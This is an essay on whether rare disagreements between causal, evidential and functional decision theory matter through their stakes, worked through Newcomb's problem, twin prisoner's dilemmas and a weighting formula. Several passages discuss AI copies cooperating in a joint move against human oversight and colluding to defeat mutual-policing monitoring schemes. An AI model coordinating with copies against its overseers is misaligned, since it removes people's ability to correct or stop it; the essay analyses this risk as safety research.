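# Whether rare disagreements between decision theories matter more through their stakes than their frequency

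## Three decision theories and the dispute over their rare disagreements

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. Three rival theories are causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). All three recommend the same act in most everyday situations. They disagree in a small class of cases, chiefly those in which an agent's choice carries information about something the agent cannot affect, such as what an identical copy of it is choosing elsewhere. Which theory an AI system follows could still matter, despite how rarely the theories disagree, because the exceptions may include the gravest choices the system will ever face, such as whether to act together with many similar systems against human oversight.

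### Three readings of "if I do this"

All three theories start from expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome o a number U(o) for how good it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability if the agent performs act a, adds up the products, and picks the act with the highest total. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), who set out FDT in *Functional Decision Theory*, say the theories differ only in how they interpret this "if".

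EDT is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news about the results. Its "if" is the "if" of learning something:

EDT value of a = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is an ordinary conditional probability, the confidence the agent would have in outcome o on learning that it had done a.

CDT is the view that one should choose the act that can be expected to cause the best results:

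CDT value of a = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The do( ) notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means that an outside intervention sets the act to a and leaves everything the act does not cause as it was. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates the difference between the two suppositions with a historical example in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Suppose we learn that Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944. Since we know Hitler never used any, we infer that something must have stopped him, perhaps sabotage. If we instead ask what would have happened if Germany had had them, we expect that he would have used them. EDT uses the first kind of supposition and CDT uses the second.

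FDT is the view that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, yet anyone who supposes that this sum comes out differently must suppose it of both. If both calculators are pink, that is a coincidence, so supposing one of them green changes nothing about the other. A follower of FDT treats its decision like the sum. When it imagines deciding otherwise, it imagines every copy of its procedure, and every accurate prediction of it, changing to match, while anything merely correlated with its decision stays the same.

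MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write FDT's supposition as an intervention on the agent's decision rule instead of its act. They concede that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would find the probabilities this requires. A given procedure can logically have only one output on a given input, so FDT requires the agent to suppose something mathematically false when it considers any other output. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of the theory, that anything follows from a falsehood in ordinary mathematics, so FDT would give no definite advice without a special account of such suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of such an account as the theory's main drawback, but a technical one, since people reason about unproved or false mathematical claims all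 the time. FDT's recommendations in the cases below are clear enough without it.

Yudkowsky and Soares say the theories agree when events correlate with the agent's action only because the action causes them. In an example from Schwarz's chapter, a student thinks that studying gives a 90% chance of passing an exam and not studying a 20% chance. Passing after studying is worth 1, failing after studying −8, passing without studying 5 and failing without studying −2. Studying then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. If studying causes the whole difference between 90% and 20%, conditioning on the act and intervening on it give the same expected values. FDT gives them too, since no copy or predictor is involved, so all three theories recommend studying.

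### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case of disagreement in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing, or left it empty if she predicted two-boxing.

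Let utility be proportional to money. Under EDT the agent asks what to expect on learning its own choice:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing, by a wide margin. Under CDT, the agent's choice cannot affect what is in the opaque box. If q is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever q is, so CDT recommends it. FDT recommends one-boxing, as EDT does, but for a different reason. The predictor has in effect run the agent's procedure in advance, so an agent that supposes the procedure yields "one box" also supposes that the million is there.

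After more than fifty years, philosophers still disagree about who is right. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves a millionaire, while nearly everyone who takes two leaves with a thousand. Two-boxers reply with an analogy found in Schwarz's chapter. People who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but flying business class did not make them richer. Two-boxers also ask the agent to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whatever the friend sees, she will advise taking both boxes, and it seems odd to reject advice you know a better-informed friend would give.

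EDT and CDT can disagree even when the predictor is far less than 99% reliable. Lewis (1979) calculated the required reliability in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. Let r be the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. The two theories disagree whenever the agent's estimate of the predictor's reliability, averaged over the two possible choices, exceeds (1 + r)/2. With prizes of a thousand and a million, r is 0.001, so the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss.

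### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Lewis wanted the formula because he thought that Newcomb's problem, stripped of its stage props, was already familiar. In a prisoner's dilemma two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Now let the other player be a copy, so that each faces a mirrored choice, a choice that another agent will match because both run the same or a very similar decision procedure. The research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (August 2026), which concerns the training of a language model, uses conveniently small payoffs:

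| Points to the agent | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 2 | 0 |

In effect each player decides whether to pay one point so that the other receives two.

CDT treats the copy's choice as fixed but unknown. If the copy cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 and defecting is worth 2q. Defecting is better by exactly one point, just as two-boxing was better by exactly $1,000. Under EDT, with a perfect copy, each choice is conclusive evidence that the copy makes the same choice. Cooperating is therefore worth 1 and defecting 0, so EDT recommends cooperation. FDT also recommends cooperation, because the same procedure produces both players' choices and the agent evaluates that procedure's output for both at once.

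Few copies are perfect, so suppose the agent thinks the other will match its choice with probability m, whichever way it chooses. Then the EDT value of cooperating is m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1, that of defecting is 2(1 − m), and cooperation wins when m exceeds 3/4. Lewis's formula gives the same threshold. The small prize is the one point saved by defecting and the large one is the two points that the other's cooperation brings, so r is 1/2 and (1 + r)/2 is 3/4. EDT therefore recommends cooperating with a partner who is 80% likely to decide alike, the figure in Schwarz's chapter for two human prisoners of similar character. If the likelihood is only 70%, EDT joins CDT in recommending defection.

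Two runs of one language model are an in-between case. The model's output is partly random, so the runs can choose differently even on an identical prompt, but they share the same probability c of cooperating. If each cooperates independently with that probability, the average score is c² − c(1 − c) + 2c(1 − c) = c, so each run does better on average when the model is more likely to cooperate. A run that follows EDT treats its own cooperation as evidence that c is high, whereas a run that follows CDT treats c as fixed, whatever its value, and defecting this once then earns one point more.

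Lewis claims that the two puzzles are "one and the same problem" because he treats the other prisoner as a predictor. I get my million if and only if you leave your thousand, and your choice helps predict mine, as a simulation of me would. In *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, Badici (2023) reports the objection that the agents in the two cases differ in what they know. The calculations above hold whether or not that objection succeeds, since they use only the payoffs and the agent's beliefs about the other player.

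### Evidential and functional decision theory are not one theory

In both cases so far CDT stands alone, but EDT and FDT also disagree with each other in the smoking lesion, a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In this problem, a lesion causes both a liking for smoking and cancer, so smokers get cancer more often even though smoking does not cause it. In the version in Schwarz's chapter, smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility and cancer takes away 10. The agent's probability of cancer is 0.8 given that it smokes and 0.2 given that it does not. The EDT value of smoking is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and that of refraining is 0.2 × (−10) = −2. EDT therefore recommends giving up a harmless pleasure because smoking would be evidence of cancer. CDT recommends smoking, since the decision does not affect whether the agent has the lesion. FDT also recommends smoking,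 because the lesion is neither a copy of the agent's decision procedure nor a predictor of its output, so the agent has no reason to imagine the lesion changing along with the decision.

Defenders of EDT reply that such a lesion would work through a felt desire, or "tickle". They argue that once the agent has noticed this desire, smoking gives no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT recommends smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a version of EDT can avoid the problem this way, but point out that the same version two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. It would then disagree with FDT in Newcomb's problem instead of in the smoking case.

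There is a further split when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. The act is no longer news about the contents, so EDT now agrees with CDT that one should take both boxes. FDT still recommends leaving the thousand, because the million is there only if the predictor foresaw a procedure that leaves it. With the standard version of EDT the verdicts line up like this:

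| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | refrain | smoke |
| Newcomb's problem, both boxes transparent | two boxes | two boxes | one box |

Each of the three theories disagrees with the other two in some case. An AI system that cooperates with its copies has therefore shown only that it does not follow CDT in that case. Its cooperation leaves open whether it would smoke in the smoking lesion problem, or what it would do in the transparent Newcomb problem, where it can see the million.

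### The reassurance and the reply

A divergence is a decision in which two of the theories recommend different acts to an agent with the same beliefs and goals. The goals must be the same because changing them can remove the disagreement. Schwarz, who defends CDT, suggests that anyone who wants agents to cooperate with their twins should make the agents care about each other rather than change their decision theory. If an agent values its copy's points as much as its own, the payoffs above give joint totals of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 when only one cooperates and 0 for mutual defection. Cooperating then adds a point whatever the copy does, so CDT recommends it and the divergence disappears.

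A philosopher may use a decision theory to judge whether a choice was rational, while an engineer may want a machine that chooses in accordance with one. Someone can accept a theory as the standard of rationality and still want a machine that doesn't follow it. For example, a believer in CDT can think that building a one-boxing machine would have the best effects. The dispute about AI systems is about how the machine is disposed to choose, and whether the differences between the theories affect its choices enough to worry about.

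The reassurance can be set out as an argument in four steps:

1. In everyday dealings CDT, EDT and FDT recommend the same acts.
2. Divergences arise only in a small class of unusual decisions.
3. A difference between decision theories matters in proportion to how often it changes what an agent does.
4. So it hardly matters which of the theories an AI system follows.

The first two steps have respectable backing. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that CDT is badly wrong, accept that it agrees with FDT in simple settings. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, places the disagreements between EDT and CDT in "exotic" problems, typically ones with a highly accurate predictor. Schwarz writes that Newcomb's problem "practically never arises in worlds like ours". In 1979, Lewis responded to people who similarly refused to draw lessons from "goofball cases" unlike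 the decisions of real life. He answered that prisoner's dilemmas are all too common in real life. Schwarz also allows that situations structured like the prisoner's dilemma with a twin arguably come up often. The second step is therefore safer for Newcomb's problem than for dilemmas between partners who think alike.

None of these authors draws the conclusion, though, and it depends on the third step. Frequency is a fair guide to importance when all mistakes are about equally serious. The reply starts from the point that frequency is a poor guide when some mistakes are much worse than others. For example, a smoke alarm with a dead battery behaves just like a working one on almost every day of the year, but it fails when there is a fire.

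1. How much it matters which theory an AI system follows depends on how often the theories diverge and also on how much hangs on each divergence.
2. Divergences arise above all where other agents mirror or predict a choice, and AI systems, which people can copy and inspect, are likely to meet such choices more often than humans do.
3. These choices may include a joint move against oversight, an act by several AI systems that succeeds only if enough of them take part, and that removes people's ability to correct or stop them.
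4. The theories may diverge over whether to take part, and the result could be impossible to undo.
5. So the choice of theory could matter a great deal even if divergences stay rare.

MacDermott and colleagues come closest to stating this in print. They observe that humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors, whereas other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's code and weights. They also discuss proposals for keeping AI systems honest by having several of them police one another. These proposals rely on a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The designers hope for an equilibrium of mutual defection, in which each system informs on the others. But agents that follow EDT or FDT can avoid mutual defection when they face their own copies. The systems might then "collude against their overseers", which MacDermott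 and colleagues consider potentially catastrophic.

Others support parts of the reply. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note that theorists have often treated evidential reasoning as a philosophical curiosity with little bearing on human agents. They consider it much more appropriate for AI agents, which may use the same module to make their decisions. The research note on the language model Kimi goes further, saying that the decision-theoretic attitudes of more powerful models could be "extremely important" for how well the future goes.

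The reply's third and fourth steps depend heavily on the word "may". AI systems will almost certainly face their own copies often, since many users already run the same few models. It is much less clear that the three theories would disagree about a joint move against oversight. If they all agree on a choice, however grave, its gravity is no reason to care which theory the system follows. The reply also doesn't support any particular theory. Cooperation between two copies looks sensible when they are setting prices at a fair, but it looks like conspiracy when people have set one copy to watch the other, so someone who accepts every step of the argument could take it as a reason to want AI systems that follow CDT.

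## How often the theories disagree

The reassurance starts from the claim that CDT, EDT and FDT recommend the same acts in everyday dealings. People could often gain by letting each other down, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but the theories usually still agree because most dealings last more than one round. CDT recommends letting the other person down in a single round, but the prospect of further rounds is usually enough to make the theories agree.

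### Repetition, reputation and contracts

*Discounted Repeated Games*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses the standard payoffs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The slides also describe the grim trigger strategy, in which a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever.

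Suppose a follower of CDT faces a partner who plays grim trigger. Let δ, the discount factor, be how much a point in the next round counts compared with a point now. It is below 1 if the agent is impatient or thinks the dealings may stop. The agent's two plans then have these values:

- always cooperate: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- defect now and ever after: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 3 and 5 − 4δ, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ is 1/2 or more. If δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14. If δ is 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* gives the general threshold as (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the lone defector's payoff, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection.

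In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, CDT recommends cooperating if defecting today would cause the partner to defect tomorrow. EDT and FDT count the same effect, so the theories agree. Against a partner who always defects, CDT recommends defecting. The course notes *Game Theory* explain that a causal reasoner also defects in a known last round, because cooperating then can earn nothing later. Cooperating in the round before therefore earns nothing later either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even when the players don't know which round is last, a causal reasoner may defect in a round with far higher payoffs than the rest.

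Repetition has a similar effect on Newcomb's problem. In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2005), Christoph Schmidt-Petri argues that one should take both boxes if the problem comes up once, but only one box if it repeats indefinitely. If the predictor learns from past choices, leaving the thousand today helps cause tomorrow's million, which is a reason to take one box under CDT.

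Reputation works the same way when third parties hear what the agent did and respond. A contract changes the payoffs directly. If a court takes 3 points from anyone who defects, a lone defector ends up with 2 instead of 5, and two players who both defect end up with −2 each instead of 1. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, so all three theories recommend it.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) shows how much of ordinary life an example must exclude before the theories disagree again. In Neal's example, Alice and Sue are embezzling from their employer. Each has authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other, and each can still change it to a payment of $1,000 to herself. They flee to separate countries without extradition treaties. They will never be in this situation again, can't retaliate, don't care what anyone hears about them,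 and feel no concern for each other or for the people whose money it is. Neal describes such agents as psychopathic. CDT recommends that each take the $1,000, while EDT may recommend leaving the $1,000,000 payment to the other in place.

### Dependence without disagreement

"How often do the theories disagree?" is easy to confuse with a different question, which is how often other people's behaviour depends on how one decides. A simple model separates the two. Suppose an act costs the agent c, whatever others do, and a favourable response from others is worth b. EDT recommends the act when

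P(favourable response | act) − P(favourable response | no act) > c/b

In Newcomb's problem, leaving the thousand costs $1,000 and the full box is worth $1,000,000, so the gap between the two probabilities must exceed only 0.001. In the game from the previous section, where each player in effect gives up one point so that the other gains two, the gap must exceed 1/2. These gaps are equivalent to Lewis's thresholds of 50.05% and 75% reliability.

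CDT applies the same test, but counts only the part of the gap that the act causes. FDT also counts whatever comes from copies or predictions of the agent's procedure. The theories can therefore agree even when there is a great deal of dependence. They agree if the act causes the whole gap, if the gap is too small to matter, or if the caused part is enough by itself to pass the test.

Nate Soares, who set out FDT with Yudkowsky, claims in the blog post *Newcomblike problems are the norm* that most of the problems people face in real life resemble Newcomb's. Soares counts a situation as Newcomb-like whenever knowledge of what someone will decide leaks through a channel they don't control, and others act on it. People leak such knowledge all the time, through facial expressions, posture, tone of voice and habit. At Google, Soares sometimes needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project,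 and tailored the pitch to what was likely to appeal to each of them. By Soares's definition, this put the team leads in Newcomb-like situations.

The post's most detailed example is a job interview. A candidate who comes across as confident gets the job, worth $100,000, whether they then act boldly or timidly. A candidate who comes across as shy doesn't get it, and if they act boldly they also get laughed at, which costs them $10. Candidates come across as confident if they are going to act boldly and as shy if they are going to act timidly.

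Let p be the probability the candidate assigns, during the interview, to having come across as confident. Under CDT, acting timidly is worth $100,000p and acting boldly is worth $100,000p − $10(1 − p), so CDT recommends timidity. Under EDT, if manner always matches behaviour, boldness is worth $100,000 and timidity nothing, so EDT recommends boldness. It would still do so if they matched just 50.003% of the time. FDT also recommends boldness, because the candidate's manner reflects a forecast of their own decision.

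The theories do disagree about the interview as Soares describes it, but small changes to the case can alter or remove the disagreement. In most interviews, bold answers also affect the interviewer directly. If acting boldly raised the chance of getting the job by more than one in ten thousand, that would outweigh a $10 embarrassment, and CDT would recommend it too. If instead the candidate could feel their own shyness, acting boldly would no longer be evidence about how they came across, so EDT would join CDT in recommending timidity. FDT might still recommend boldness, as it recommends leaving the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem when both boxes are transparent. Soares also accepts that a CDT follower who saw the interview coming would commit to boldness in advance.

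Soares makes broader concessions. In many Newcomb-like situations, others use what they know about the agent in ways that hardly affect the agent's payoffs. Many more don't feel like decisions. In the rest, people usually do well because they care about honour, fairness and their reputation, which changes what they stand to gain. The team leads at Google are an example of the first concession, since Soares predicted their reactions but nothing in the story gives them a reason to decide differently because of it.

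The philosopher R. A. Briggs argues in *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* that cases where the decision rules disagree are rare, and that people can often handle them by changing other parts of the problem, without settling the dispute. The court's fine, the candidate's advance commitment and a concern for the other player's payoff are examples. Most of Soares's evidence is about dependence, while Briggs's claim is about divergence, so both can be right, and for ordinary human life they probably are. Briggs's remedy works only if someone sees the problem coming and can change it.

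### Which real cases are left

Lewis turned Newcomb's problem into the prisoner's dilemma by removing inessential features one at a time. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as whether the agent gets the million depends on some process whose outcome could justify one. The ideal process would put a replica of the agent in a replica of the agent's predicament and observe what it does. But a less accurate replica can also have some predictive power, and the most readily available replica is another person in the same position, such as a fellow prisoner.

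Lewis concluded that Newcomb problems are common in real life because prisoner's dilemmas are. But he added in a footnote that every conception of rationality recommends defecting if the other player is too unlike the agent, if both are likely to choose at random, or if the small prize is a large enough fraction of the big one. Counting prisoner's dilemmas therefore overstates how often the theories disagree, even before excluding those that repetition or the law has already resolved.

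The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, agrees with Lewis, who defended CDT, about which cases are realistic. According to Schwarz's blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Ahmed rejects nearly all the proposed real-life cases in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), accepting only versions of the prisoner's dilemma. He rejects the medical cases, such as the smoking lesion, because of the "tickle" defence.

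Ahmed argues, in a passage Neal quotes at length, that the same defence may not work for the prisoner's dilemma. On that defence, if Alice already feels inclined to defect, her inclination should give her as much evidence about Sue as her final choice would. But Alice and Sue may share a way of deliberating whose result neither can foresee. Alice can then know all her beliefs, desires and passing inclinations and still not know what she will choose until she decides, so her decision gives her new evidence about Sue.

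Ahmed also treats voting in a large election as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, which would mean that the theories regularly disagree in any democracy. A single vote almost never changes the result, but a supporter's decision to vote is evidence that like-minded people will vote too. EDT can therefore recommend voting when CDT recommends staying at home. Neal points out that this disagreement requires selfish voters. The chance of deciding an election shrinks as the electorate grows, but the total benefit to everyone grows in proportion. Ordinary concern for other people can therefore give a voter a good causal reason to vote, which again removes much of the disagreement.

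Schwarz thinks that Ahmed's list of realistic cases is too short. To face Newcomb's problem, a person only has to believe that someone has predicted their choice, and an experimenter could create that belief without an exceptional predictor. In Schwarz's example, you have just swallowed a pill that stops you forming memories for a few minutes. A transparent box holds $10, an opaque one holds $1,000 or nothing, and the money goes to your favourite charity. The experimenter says that you took the same pill and faced the same choice yesterday, and that the opaque box holds $1,000 today only if you left the $10 then. You have also watched the experimenter correctly predict other people's choices, though those people could be paid actors. Schwarz expects that many people would be more than 80% confident in the story. Since c/b is only 0.01 here, EDT and CDT would recommend different choices even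 at far lower confidence.

Schwarz's other real-life candidate comes from the philosopher Michael Resnik. Calvinists who believe in predestination think God has already decided who will be saved. If they also take a godly life as a sign of salvation, they have an evidential reason to live one that doesn't depend on its effects.

Schwarz also doubts that the tickle defence removes all the medical cases. The defence assumes that agents know their own desires, but decision theory only requires them to choose the best act given the desires they actually have. Many psychological theories hold that unknown desires drive much of what people do. Schwarz constructs a version of the smoking case in which a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would accept the cancer. You don't carry the gene, but you don't know that. Refraining from smoking would be good news about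 your genes, so EDT recommends it, while CDT recommends smoking. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the story is coherent. These objections add possible cases of disagreement, but apart from the Calvinists, they don't show that many people face one.

### When one-boxing pays

Ahmed calls Newcomb's problem science-fictional. Neal replies that EDT and CDT disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance, which ordinary statistics might achieve. Neal's predictor sorts people into categories by traits such as where they were born, whether they have taken a philosophy course, their height and their brain volume. It learns how each category tends to choose by first convincing a sample of people that they face the real problem and observing their choices.

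In one of Neal's numerical examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. A predictor that always guesses the majority choice in a person's category correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it sometimes guesses at random instead, it can correctly predict 77% of each group. One-boxers would then receive $770,000 on average, and two-boxers $231,000.

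No one has run such a scheme, and Neal thinks anyone is unlikely to, for practical, ethical and financial reasons. The nearest equivalent is a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. About 65% took one box. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on those answers would have been right about 70% of the time. As Neal notes, this figure is probably too high, because they chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people. The prizes were worth only around a dollar.

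Even a good statistical predictor makes the theories disagree only if participants can't work out its prediction before they choose. Neal discusses a philosophy graduate student whose predictor asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student. If she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no new evidence about the box, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. The problem separates the theories better when the prediction is based on a trait that people can't see in themselves, such as a gene variant.

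Neal believes that two-boxing is rational in the category version, although one-boxers do better on average. Unknown common causes, such as upbringing or education, affect both a participant's choice and the choices of the people the predictor studied, and taking one box doesn't change those causes. Neal supports this with an "impersonal" version, in which the predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people in the population are one-boxers and no one's if most are two-boxers. Within any such population, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers look richer only in comparisons between populations, and participants can't choose their population. Neal sees the prisoner's dilemma between strangers the same way, since cooperators do worse than defectors from the same group.

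A predictor who is right 99.99% of the time is another matter. Neal argues that such accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts, and assumes that the simulation would itself be conscious. Participants then can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulation. A simulated participant who takes one box causes the predictor to fill the real box. If each possibility has probability 1/2 and the participant wants the real person to do well, the causal advantage of one-boxing is

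½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends one-boxing, as EDT does. If simulated participants care nothing about the real person's money, the old disagreement returns.

If Neal is right, the theories agree about the near-perfect predictor, which looks like the clearest case of disagreement, but disagree about a mediocre statistical predictor. Neal is unsure what FDT recommends when the predictor uses categories, because such a predictor doesn't model anyone's decision procedure. FDT might then recommend two-boxing, unexpectedly leaving EDT as the only theory that recommends one-boxing.

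### Copies that know their own habits

AI systems are a different case because they can have true replicas. Neal notes that a predictor could copy an AI participant's state and run the copy in an identical artificial environment on a faster computer. The predictor would then know the participant's choice in advance without any statistics. Neal leaves open whether the right choice for an AI would be the same as for a human, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one.

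Some of what keeps people cooperating may also be weaker between copies. If an instance of a model handles one task and keeps no memory of it, it can't reward or punish its partner in later rounds. But the theories diverge over a mirrored choice only if the copies have different goals. Two instances planning a trip for the same customer share a goal, so under all three theories they should help each other, whereas two instances bargaining for rival customers could face a prisoner's dilemma.

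Even then, copying by itself is not enough to make a follower of EDT cooperate. It must also be uncertain about its own habits. Suppose that both copies cooperate with the same probability, each with its own independent randomness, and that the agent doesn't know this rate. Let μ be the agent's average estimate of the rate and v its variance, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. Cooperating is then evidence that the rate is high, and defecting is evidence that it is low:

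- P(copy cooperates | agent cooperates) = μ + v/μ
- P(copy cooperates | agent defects) = μ − v/(1 − μ)

The gap between them is v/(μ(1 − μ)), the share of the uncertainty about the agent's act that comes from the agent not knowing its own rate. EDT recommends cooperation when this share exceeds c/b. With the payoffs from the training experiment on the language model Kimi, c/b is 1/2. If μ is also 1/2, the variance v must exceed 1/8 for EDT to recommend cooperation.

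An agent that knows it will either always cooperate or always defect, and thinks the two equally likely, has a variance of 1/4 in its estimate of its cooperation rate, so EDT recommends cooperation. If the agent knows its rate exactly, perhaps because it has seen the results of thousands of test runs, the variance is zero. It then learns nothing about its copy from its own act, so EDT recommends defection.

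EDT can recommend defecting even when the agent is quite uncertain about the cooperation rate. Suppose the agent considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. This uniform distribution has a variance of 1/12, which is below the 1/8 needed for EDT to recommend cooperating. If the agent cooperates, it should expect its copy to cooperate with probability 2/3, and if it defects, with probability 1/3. Cooperating is then worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3, while defecting is worth 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0 = 2/3. EDT therefore recommends defecting, as CDT does, even though the agent's partner is a copy. FDT may still recommend cooperating, because under FDT the agent considers what would follow if the shared procedure behaved differently, and the rate would then be different too.

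The result depends heavily on the payoffs. For Alice and Sue, c/b is only 0.001, so the same uniform distribution would be more than enough for EDT to recommend cooperation. Neal calculates that EDT would keep recommending it until Alice knew as much about how such people choose as if she had watched about 1,000 of them, half of whom cooperated.

How often EDT and CDT disagree about dealings between copies therefore depends partly on how familiar the dealings are. A model with a long record of settling routine disputes with its copies could estimate quite precisely how it tends to behave in them, and EDT would then usually agree with CDT. It would have no such record for a kind of choice it had never faced, so the theories could disagree about that choice even if they agreed in every routine case.

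## What gives a disagreement its weight

How often the theories disagree is only part of how much their disagreements matter, because some disagreements cost far more than others. To take account of both, sort an agent's decisions into classes, such as haggling with a copy of itself or deciding whether to report another system's misconduct. The weight of a class is

weight = n × d × s

Here n is the number of such decisions the agent can expect to face, and d is the chance that two theories give different advice in one of them. The stakes, s, are the difference in value between the results of following one theory's advice and the results of following the other's. The sum of the weights of all the classes measures how much depends on which of the two theories the agent follows.

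Two theories either agree or disagree about a fully described decision, but the formula includes a chance of disagreement because each class contains decisions that differ in their details. For example, EDT departs from CDT in a dilemma between copies only if the agent is uncertain enough about its own habits. The weight also depends on which theories one compares. The smoking lesion has some weight in a comparison of EDT with FDT, but none in a comparison of CDT with FDT, since both recommend smoking. Followers of different theories may also disagree about s itself, so the figures below are the results that an outsider, such as the system's designer, would expect from following each theory's advice.

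### Grave situations without a disagreement

The stakes of the situation, meaning the gap in value between the best and worst outcomes that could follow, are a poor measure of s because the choice may have little effect on which outcome occurs. Philosophers who study whether knowledge requires better evidence when more is at stake have distinguished several things that this measure treats as one. Worsnip (2015), in *Two Kinds of Stakes*, separates what depends on whether a claim is true from what depends on whether someone believes or relies on it. Baumann (2024), in *What's a(t) stake?*, gives the example of a tornado that may or may not hit a house. The owner has a great deal at stake but can do nothing to affect the outcome. Similarly, winning the lottery would make a huge difference to a ticket holder, but it hardly matters whether they check the result now or later.

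Baumann calls these event-stakes. Action-stakes are high when the available acts differ a lot in expected utility, so they can be low even when a great deal depends on the choice. In another of Baumann's examples, a traveller must choose between two roads, one leading to heaven and the other to hell, without any clue which is which. The two roads have the same expected utility, so the action-stakes are very low. For the same reason, s should be the gap one could expect in advance, not a gap produced by luck.

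A decision can have high action-stakes even when nothing depends on the choice of decision theory. Baumann discusses a well-known case in which a couple must deposit their pay before Monday or an important cheque will bounce. They can join a long queue at the bank on Friday or come back on Saturday, when it may be closed. If there is a fair chance that it will be closed, a lot depends on which they do. But the bank's opening hours have nothing to do with copies or predictions of the couple, so CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend queueing on Friday, and the class has zero weight because d is zero.

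The stakes of the situation set an upper limit on s, since the results of following two theories' advice can't be further apart than the best and worst possible results. The theories therefore can't diverge gravely in a trivial situation, but in a grave one they may diverge gravely, trivially or not at all.

### A ledger of agreements and divergences

Suppose an AI system will have a million dealings in which CDT and EDT agree. It will also have a thousand in which they diverge, and in each of these following the worse theory costs 1 unit. Finally, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system will face a single divergence in which following the worse theory costs 10 million units. The figures are invented, but they show how frequency and stakes combine:

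| Class of decision | Expected number of divergences (n × d) | Stakes of each divergence (s) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million dealings in which the theories agree | 0 | none | 0 |
| A thousand small divergences | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| One possible grave divergence | 0.001 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |

The grave case will probably never happen, yet it has ten times the combined weight of the thousand small divergences that will. It makes up about a millionth of the expected number of divergences but 91% of the total weight. Counting divergences is misleading here because their stakes vary by a factor of 10 million.

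The grave case would have the same weight as the small ones if its probability were 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. The case's probability is the chance that the situation arises multiplied by the chance that the theories diverge in it. If those chances are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the probability is 1 in 1,000, as in the table. If both are 1 in 100, it is 1 in 10,000, the break-even point. If the theories are certain to agree, the case has no weight, however high the stakes.

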